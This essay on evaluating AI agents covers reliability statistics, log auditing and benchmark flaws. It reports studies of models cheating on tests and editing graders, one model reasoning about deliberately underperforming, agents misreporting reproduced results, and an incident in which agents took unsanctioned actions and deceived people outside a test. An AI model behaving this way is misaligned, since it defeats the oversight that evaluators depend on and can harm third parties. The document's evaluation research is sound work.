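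In practice, an agent often succeeds at a task on some runs and fails it on others. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models attempted each of 200 τ²-bench tasks 50 times. Depending on the model, between 94 and 123 of the tasks had both successes and failures. The researchers had used one of the models to help select the 200 tasks from a larger set, so the share may be different in the full test. Still, for about half of these 200 tasks, a single run would have given a result that another run could contradict.

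*AgentChangeBench* (2025) criticises pass^k for treating all failures equally, whether the agent gets a small detail wrong or misunderstands the whole task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats consistency as only one part of reliability. The review also covers whether performance holds up despite rewording and broken tools, whether the agent is right when it is confident, how likely it is to break a rule, and, for agents that act on the outside world, whether the system can recover from a failure. Most of these can still be scored by counting results if someone runs the right tests.

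### How many clean trials are enough

Before an agent acts alone, its operator often needs to rule out failures so rare that a test may not show any. Suppose that an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

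(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same calculation to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication. By that calculation, 100 operations without a complication aren't enough to rule out a complication rate of 3%.

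The prescription-renewal agent had to reach an error rate of 0.4% to be as safe without a doctor's review as with it. Showing this takes about 750 renewals with no errors. By contrast, Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks. That is sensible early in development, when each change to an agent has a large effect, but 50 trials with no failures only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

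These figures also underestimate how many trials the operator will probably need. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000 fails a third as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed to support the same limit rises to about 4,700. An operator who repeats the test until a run has no failures, and disregards the earlier runs, has not shown that the agent meets the limit.

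### What has to be true of the trials

The 3/*p* rule assumes independent trials, and agent tests often repeat the same tasks. Suppose a team runs 50 booking tasks 60 times each and sees no failures. Those 3,000 runs would be good evidence about those 50 tasks. But if some kinds of booking always fail, the team still has a sample of only 50 bookings, so the upper bound on the share that fail is about 6%. Trials can also affect each other through the test environment. Anthropic found that its language model, Claude, gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the history of code changes left over from previous trials. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for each attempt.

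The rule also depends on the system staying the same. After a change of model, prompt or tools, the old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one, and the operator has to test that too.

The test cases must resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. A simulated customer may give up after one refusal, while a real one would call back four times with a new story each time. Even a representative sample will contain few of the unusual cases where an error does the most damage, such as a patient taking two interacting drugs.

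Finally, a clean run may still contain failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, to about 6/*n*. Computers are now fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of trials, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that more of the doubt then shifts to the test software and the "oracle", the part that decides whether each result is correct.

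### What safety engineers concluded

Safety engineers dealt with these numbers long before language models. The most quoted requirement for critical systems in airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this requirement allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

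They asked how long software would have to run without failing before anyone could believe such a figure. Starting from no prior knowledge, and assuming a constant failure rate, they found that the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ clean hours is

*R* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. Establishing even odds for a billion more hours would take a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more must already more or less believe that the system will run that long.

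Evidence about how engineers built the software was not enough either. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, the same reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of doing so again. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real software and surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence helped, but far less than the requirements demanded.

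Aviation regulators nonetheless turned to process evidence. Their software standard, DO-178, sorts software by how severe the consequences of a failure could be and requires more checking where they are worse. For the most critical software, this includes an expensive form of testing in which engineers show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the result. The standard sets no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods for estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this position as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later admitted that some readers called this paraphrase a caricature.

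Other industrial rules give statistical evidence a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its strictest level, but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

This precedent supports process audits less strongly than it seems to. Regulators asked for process evidence because the failures were too rare to count, but they hadn't shown how much the required practices reduced them. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers still disagreed about what reliability they could claim for a system built to a given level of IEC 61508.

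British nuclear guidelines took a different approach, which may be more useful for agents. Under them, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants were to get the rest of their safety from separate, redundant mechanisms. The same approach could work for an agent that writes prescriptions. Showing directly that fewer than 1 in 100,000 prescriptions do harm would take about 300,000 trials with no harm. Showing that the agent is wrong at most once in 1,000 prescriptions would take about 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that a separate dose checker misses at most 1 in 100 of the agent's errors would take about 300 more. Together, the agent and checker would give roughly the same protection.

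That calculation assumes that the agent and the checker fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini warn that different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The 300 trials of the checker should therefore use errors that the agent actually makes.

### Collecting the trials in use

A clinic can't easily assemble 30,000 realistic test cases, but a network of clinics may process that many renewals in two months. The natural reply to the 3/*p* problem is therefore to deploy the agent in stages, starting with a small share of cases and few permissions, and to extend both as results accumulate. Live cases also solve the problem of realism, at least for the clinics and patients included so far.

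Long use can establish reliability that no test could. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers of conventional machines make one small improvement at a time and leave each in service long enough to build a convincing record. They are more cautious about software, because a fix may introduce a new fault, and some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. An agent whose supplier replaces the model every few months may never stay the same long enough to collect 30,000 trials. Past success also does not guarantee future reliability. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

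Operators also have to notice failures in use. Anthropic lists several drawbacks of monitoring live systems, including that problems reach users first and that the operator often has no correct answer to compare with. If a network handles 500 renewals a day and a wrong dose takes 30 days to show up as an illness, the agent will have processed 15,000 renewals before anyone sees the first one. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about 15 patients will have received a wrong prescription by then, and stopping the agent will not help any whose kidneys have already failed.

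An airline can refund 15 wrong baggage charges in an afternoon, so it can learn from live bookings at little cost. Rare disasters are harder to learn about, even where most errors are trivial. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 causes $10 million of damage that nobody can undo. The expected loss is $100 per action, but there is about a 97% chance that 3,000 trials would include no such failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may set looser requirements for a system's early life, but they want people to make that choice openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of justifying it by overstating the technical evidence.

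## The view that the process and the sources must be audited

A count of failures, in tests or in use, includes only those the grader can detect. Kirgis and colleagues, from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisations Transluce and Apollo Research, and elsewhere, argue that a score can't justify deploying an agent unless someone has also analysed its logs. They don't claim that log analysis is sufficient.

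### What a score leaves open

An operator that deploys an agent based on a test score infers that the agent has the ability the test's designers wanted to measure, that this ability will be useful in the operator's setting, and that the agent will act safely while using it. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the first inference under internal validity, the second under external validity, and the third under safety evaluation.

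Internal validity fails when an agent gets the right answer without using the ability being tested. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but it read some text files instead. A grader that checks only the figure would credit the agent with a skill it hadn't used. Scores can also be too low. On the CORE-Bench benchmark, overly strict margins for numerical answers led evaluators to underestimate the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by 17%.

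The example for external validity comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in published software. According to Kirgis and colleagues, METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the fixes that passed. Many had problems such as unreadable code or disregard for the project's conventions. This is good evidence against trusting the score but weaker evidence for reading logs, because a maintainer can see bad code in the finished fix. Logs are more useful for finding where agents get stuck. If web agents mostly fail at pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), an operator whose site has neither can expect them to do better there than on the benchmark.

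On safe conduct, Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 produced reasoning text about deliberately doing badly on a test of its capabilities, then answered honestly. A model that gave the same answers without producing such text would get the same score, so no grader that looks only at the answers could distinguish the two models, however well designed.

### Treating log reading as measurement

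Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to stop asking open-ended questions such as "did the agent cheat?" They propose four principles for log reading, which they treat as a measurement that has its own errors.

The evaluator should first choose what to validate, because that determines which errors matter. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, mainly needs to avoid missing one. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 deletes a database, and an automated reader flags every deletion along with 1% of the harmless runs. It will flag about 11 runs in 1,000, which a person can check in an afternoon. But an evaluator who used the raw number of flags to estimate how often deletions happen would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 11.

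The record must also be complete enough to answer the question. A reader needs the booking agent's full instructions to judge whether it took a shortcut, and the grade for each run to judge whether the shortcut affected the score. Kirgis and colleagues concede that these conditions sound obvious, but report that failing to meet them often prevents an analysis from working.

Next, the evaluator has to show that the labels are right. An airline might start by asking whether its agent is careless about baggage, read some example logs, and narrow the question to a rule that flags any run in which the agent enters a number of paid bags without having retrieved the customer's membership level. People then label a sample of logs that weren't used to write the rule, and the airline compares their labels with the automated ones. It should report both precision (the share of flagged runs that should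 have been flagged) and recall (the share of runs that should have been flagged that the automated reader did flag).

Finally, the evaluator relates the labels to outcomes. If almost all shortcuts occur in runs that failed anyway, they have done little to inflate the score. If they occur in both failed and successful runs, the evaluator can calculate a risk ratio. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, the agent skips the membership lookup in 200 and gets 150 of those bookings right (75%). It does the lookup in the other 800 and gets 760 right (95%). The ratio is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79, so a correct booking is about a fifth less likely when the agent skips the lookup.

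That doesn't show that skipping the lookup causes errors. The agent may skip it mostly in long, confused conversations that would have gone wrong anyway. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. The airline could have the harness force the lookup in a random half of conversations and compare the bookings. That comparison of outcomes would settle a hypothesis that came from reading the logs.

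### Acceptable steps and traceable sources

People who call for audits often merge the demand to audit an agent's steps with the demand for provenance for its claims and actions. An agent can satisfy either demand without satisfying the other.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, piece of code and result at checkpoints. The researchers had it build a model to predict how mutations change a protein's function, and told it to avoid the data reserved for the final test. A second agent, which they use to query the saved record, traced some stored predictions back to a download of that data. The researchers found the problem because the provenance of the predictions was intact, but the process that produced them was unacceptable. They returned to a checkpoint from before the download, blocked access to the source, and resumed from there.

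The reverse happens when every step is permitted but nobody can tell where a number came from. A process audit would pass run A of the airline example, with its unexplained zero for bags, as long as the airline's policy doesn't require a membership lookup. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a more serious case. Agents had to reproduce published results, but some tasks were missing data or code. When the prompt pushed the agents to confirm the published finding, they sometimes filled the gaps with numbers from the paper they were supposed to reproduce. Opening that paper is a normal part of the task, so a reviewer would have to trace the numbers to see that they were worthless as a reproduction.

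An audit can check for both kinds of failure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) audits the process of customer-service agents by checking whether their actions obey the policy. It also checks whether their statements have a source by comparing what they tell the customer with the policy text, the tool calls they made, and the data those tools returned. On τ-bench, it found at least one violation in 27–78% of the runs that had passed, though its method counts a misstated rule as heavily as a forbidden refund. The method also needs a written policy, and it can't detect bad reasoning that happens to lead to acceptable actions and statements.

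A clean log with full provenance can still mislead if it covers only one of many analyses that were run. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents different personas and had them answer the same question from the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, each in line with its persona's beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 teams of human researchers had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap in the human teams' estimates. Miao and colleagues think the main problem is often selective reporting from many defensible analyses, rather than flawed analyses. Someone who runs twenty analyses and publishes the most convenient one can give an auditor a flawless log of it, so the auditor also needs to know about the other nineteen.

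### Watching agents in use

Kirgis and colleagues focus mainly on tests. Once an agent is in use, it deals with banks, websites and strangers that have no information about its test results and may not recognise it as an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs for this situation.

An identifier shows the other party that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It might also include who is responsible for the agent, what tools it has, and whether it meets certain security standards. A bank could then refuse requests from agents that don't meet its standards.

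Real-time monitoring would probably have to be automated, and it works best for breaches of clear rules because there is little time to decide. For example, the company running an agent could hold a large payment until the user confirms it, much as banks do when they suspect fraud. If agents carry identifiers, a monitor could also look for problems that appear only across several agents, such as a group raising prices together.

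Activity logs are meant to help people investigate harms that nobody recognises at the time. A hiring agent might favour the wrong candidates for years before anyone notices the pattern, so its logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired. Chan and colleagues want the level of detail in logs to depend on the risk, because a full record of what an agent does for someone reveals a great deal about that person.

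Adoption has been patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AIs. Seven published stable technical details that let websites recognise their traffic, while six used details that made them look like a person browsing with Chrome. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that websites could verify their source. Five agents could be watched live, at least during critical actions. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and another six provided only summaries of their reasoning.

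Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the agents, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The developers may well keep undisclosed logs. Those logs would help an internal investigation, but not a customer who wants to know what an agent did.

Signed requests have since made some progress. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a method that lets websites check an agent's signature against a registered key, and a program at the internet company Cloudflare that recognises signed agents. *terms.txt* (2026) cites the method's protocol as an Internet-Draft, a working document that is not yet a finished standard. The method is also voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that it can't help with browsing agents that don't identify themselves. Even a valid signature shows only who sent the request, not whether a simple script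 used the agent's credentials or whether the steps that led to the request were acceptable.

In a blog post also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan adds that information doesn't reduce risk unless someone is ready to act on it. An airline gains little from logging every wrong charge if it has nobody to issue refunds.

### When a better test would do as well

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, and their replies are not equally strong.

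Many of the problems found in logs are faults in the test, so perhaps evaluators should just build better tests. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but reply that nobody can anticipate every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents become more capable. Agents have already modified the code that grades them so that it reports success. This is a convincing reason to read logs to discover faults, but a much weaker reason to judge agents by their logs permanently, because the usual remedy for a known shortcut is to change the test. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar when their log analysis uncovered errors or ambiguities in half of the airline tasks. They removed those tasks and recalculated the scores.

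Evaluators can also find some faults without logs. A grader that searches an answer for the word "Paris" will accept "not Paris", and its designer can discover this by testing it on a dozen prepared answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats logs as helpful for catching such mistakes, but says evaluators almost always need to read them to confirm that an agent's tools stayed available throughout a test. That seems right, since a score of zero doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong tool or the tool was down.

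Supporters of auditing argue that the objection "a win is a win" confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and some ways of winning don't carry over. Some web agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, but an agent serving an airline's customers would have no answer file to copy.

This reply is much weaker when the trial is the real work. If a network of clinics counts the harmful errors in 30,000 live renewals, it isn't relying on a sandbox to predict anything, at least while its patients and the agent stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues also want to know whether an agent that succeeded would still succeed after a small change to the harness or the environment. Logs can help identify which changes to try, but the direct way to find out is to make the change and run the agent again.

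The remaining cases involve conduct that doesn't affect any result. A simple check of the tool calls reveals some of it, such as opening the wrong patient's record. But if an agent reasons about deceiving its evaluators and then behaves well, the log is the only thing to examine. The reply holds in that case, provided the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

The third objection is that reading logs at scale requires language models and complicated instructions, so someone must then evaluate those models too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a fixed text for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. This is plausible for a question such as whether the agent issued a refund before the customer confirmed it. People can also evaluate the reader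 by checking a sample of its labels, without needing another model to do so.

The reply is weaker for research agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists failures that often can't be found by reading alone, such as wrong units or test data that has leaked into training. The paper's automated judge can therefore access the agent's working environment and is told to rerun calculations that need little compute when a claim looks suspicious. It must also fill in a separate section for each stage of the project, because a general request to criticise the run tends to produce comments about whatever stood out near the end. Rerunning a calculation is an outcome test of an intermediate result, so for failures like these the best addition to a final score may be scores for intermediate results.

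Automated labels can also have subtler faults. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that a detector could apply its rule correctly and still give a misleading description of the run. *Transect* (2026) warns that evaluations are becoming harder to interpret as runs grow longer and agents do more work in parallel.

Kirgis and colleagues claim that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs, but this depends on what the reader is looking for. A behavior that appears in one run in five has about a 96% chance of turning up in 15 randomly chosen logs. For a failure that happens once in 5,000 runs, the 3/*p* rule gives about 15,000 logs for a similar chance. Log reading has an advantage when a rare harm has a more common precursor. Suppose that the renewal agent skips the dose check in 1 run in 50, but a patient comes to harm in only 1 in 5,000. A careful reader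 has about a 95% chance of finding a skipped check in 150 logs, far fewer than the 15,000 needed for the same chance of finding the harm. This is probably the best argument for auditing the process of an agent whose failures are rare and serious. It works only if skipping the check leads to harm, which the operator has to establish separately.

### Keeping a log, reading it, and dictating the steps

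Rules could require an operator to keep a log, have someone read it, or make the agent follow prescribed steps. Keeping a log is the easiest of these to justify, because nobody can foresee every failure or record a run after it has gone wrong. With a log, the operator can decide later what to look for. The main drawbacks are the storage required and the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues note that some business customers pay for services that keep no logs, and that the supplier can still monitor these services for abuse in real time. A program can therefore check an agent's actions without keeping a lasting record of them, but nobody will then be able to investigate a harm discovered a year later.

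Requiring someone to read the logs takes more justification, because skilled readers are expensive and a log can be complete without being usable. In one experiment by Queen and colleagues, automated auditors looked for errors the researchers had planted in reports by several research agents. For one agent, all three auditors missed that a report no longer warned about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the log, but scattered across separate experiments. Reading the logs can also clear an agent of suspicion, which a score can't do. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers examined the raw model calls and all the submitted code from two projects. They found no significant reward hacking, and were surprised that the agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to generalise from,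 but someone who read only the finished papers could not have ruled out hidden failed experiments.

Neither argument shows that anyone should dictate the agent's steps. If operators can't foresee how an agent will fail, they probably can't foresee every good way for it to succeed either. Anthropic's tests that required tool calls in a fixed order rejected valid solutions. Regulators have been reluctant to prescribe even how evaluators should work. El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the EU's AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty but gives little guidance on what it should involve, and that US standards and guidance take a similar approach.

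Some steps are still worth requiring, each for its own reason. An airline should require its agent to get a customer's explicit consent before charging a card, because the customer is entitled to refuse even a correct charge. It could also require a membership lookup before the agent enters a bag count, if the experiment with forced lookups showed that they prevent wrong bills. It has no comparable reason to require that lookup before the agent searches for flights.

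## How often results mislead about tool-using agents

Half of the airline tasks in τ-bench are faulty, and the faults made agents look much worse than they were. Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all running in the same simple harness.

### Airline scores that were too low

Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents almost never completed (under 5% of the time) and that the more capable models failed relatively often. A bad answer key can make better models score worse. For example, if an airline's policy forbids cancelling a ticket but the answer key requires the cancellation, an agent that obeys the policy fails, while a careless one may pass.

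Two language models then read the logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues checked each task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring compensation the customer didn't qualify for. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, such as telling it to cancel a reservation without saying which one. The remaining eight had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

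Across all 50 tasks, the models' average pass^5 (the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed) was 20.8%. On the 25 sound tasks it was 40.0%. Since each half of the test counts equally, the average on the flawed half, *x*, follows from

(40.0 + *x*) / 2 = 20.8,

which gives *x* = 1.6%. The flawed tasks were therefore close to impossible to pass reliably, and an airline that trusted the original figure would have underestimated the agents by about half. Removing the tasks cured the problem.

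The search could find only scores that were too low, because the language models were instructed to stop once they found that a run had passed. The audit by Cao and colleagues included passing runs and found violations in many of them, so the same test can understate how often agents finish a task and overstate how well they follow the policy.

The count of 25 also depends partly on judgement. Researchers at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks by hand and flagged 24. The two teams agreed that 20 tasks were flawed and disagreed about nine others. The two language models flagged 33 and 35 tasks, so an evaluator who relied on either alone would have thrown out about two-thirds of the test.

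### Equal scores, unequal losses

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

Two agents can differ this much because pass^5 counts an improper refund the same as a harmless mistake, such as stopping too early. The difference would cost an airline even more once customers learned that they could get improper refunds by insisting.

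Kirgis and colleagues present this comparison as an argument for reading logs. But an improper refund changes the database, so τ-bench's grader should already fail most of these runs, and the airline could get a similar comparison by counting improper payments separately from other failures. The log would still show whether the agent paid because the customer pressed it or because it misread the rule, and whether it promised a refund that it never issued. The fourfold gap is good evidence that equal scores can hide such differences, but it is a poor guide to how large they usually are, because the comparison covers only thirteen tasks and both models are old by 2026 standards.

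### One set of runs, three time horizons

Scores can also be far too high. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from the same runs, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

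| How METR counts the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The test contains over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's method fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

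*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In ten invented runs on tasks that need about 12 hours of expert work, the model succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three, and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3/10, so the curve has already fallen below one half and the horizon is shorter than 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7/10 and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator drops the cheating runs, the rate is 3/6 and the horizon is about 12 hours.

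The real estimates are much further apart because few tasks in the test are long enough to show where the curve falls. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, but the longest tasks take about a day, so the figure is extrapolated far beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. After discarding the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

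Each way of counting runs in which a model cheated has its own bias. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model for tricks such as finding the expected answer in hidden source code, which a real software project would not contain. Discarding them makes the estimate too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs will be the easier ones.

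METR considers none of the three figures robust. They depend on how much of the cheating it detected, and it believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It reports detecting cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same type of harness, but gives no percentage. To judge the model's ability, METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

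A grader that checked only results would have accepted the cheating runs and produced the estimate of more than 270 hours, at least 24 times METR's standard estimate.

### How often agents cheat in tests

GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, and broader counts of cheating give much lower figures. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published results from a search of the centre's old test logs. They counted a run as cheating when the model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the test was built. CAISI's *Background* explains that this definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule, because any unintended solution spoils the measurement.

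On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs, usually by finding a published solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark, models looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in another 0.2%. The highest cheating rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, in which a model must exploit a known security flaw. Some models produced the required effect without using the flaw.

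These averages hide large differences between models and tasks. CAISI found five cases of models tricking the tests on SWE-bench Verified, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, one of five models tested. Those cases made up about 1% of its 498 tasks. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models used the same loopholes in the same few, so the 4.8% reflects those tasks more than the models. Its developers have since tightened the benchmark, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that two fixes stopped agents from cheating and lowered their success rates.

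Unsuccessful cheating was far more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench guessed at least once without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none of the guesses was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests that would grade them, but the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. In both cases, the outcome test was enough to keep the shortcut from succeeding, and no one had to read a log.

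CAISI's figures are lower bounds. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several language models scored each log for signs of cheating. People then confirmed the successful cases, which removed false alarms but could not recover cases the language models had missed. CAISI had also collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of runs on each benchmark. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

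In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a newer count, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which used an automated monitor to look for attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests. The rates in AISI's chart range from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each of the five models had 475 runs. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the test can distinguish the highest rate from the lowest but can't rank the three OpenAI models, whose rates lie between 11.4% and 14.1%.

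AISI's figures count attempts to cheat and CAISI's table counts successes, so comparing them does not show that cheating rose sharply. AISI also reads logs by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of training matter more. CAISI cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks impossible to pass without cheating. Both findings could be right if stronger models are no more likely to take shortcuts in general but are better at finding one when nothing else works.

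### Code that passes its tests but not a review

A passing result can mislead even if the agent has not cheated. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents. They decided whether they would accept each fix into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

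METR also gave the maintainers 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI fixes probably reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, and METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

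The "roughly half" estimate is imprecise. METR's published rates imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI fixes that had passed. The estimate adjusts for the human acceptance rate, which is based on only 47 fixes and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points that METR's intervals leave out. The adjusted share of rejected fixes would be about a third if the true human rate were 55%, and a little over half if it were 81%. There is a gap in either case, and it appeared in all three projects.

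The maintainers' reasons varied widely in seriousness. Some fixes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some failed to solve the original problem. In the last group, the automated tests had missed a bug. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

METR's study was in some ways easy on the agents, since the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for. It was also harder than normal practice because the agents had one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. METR expects better prompting would remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

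The maintainers saw only the finished code, so the study compares two outcome tests. Scores were much lower on the test with the better-informed judge.

### Harm outside the task

Some failures don't show up in an agent's finished work. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents could reach the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

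A final score would have shown whether each agent solved the challenge, but not whether it tried to trick a stranger on the way. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July, and AISI discovered it only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped the runs within an hour. Log analysis played no part in the alarm, but the count of 19 depends on it, because staff worked out the extent of the behaviour by scanning and reading the logs of all 122 runs.

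The actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none.

These percentages are hard to apply to other settings. The runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, although agents in other runs behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that it is unclear how far the agents treated the outside world as part of a fictional test.

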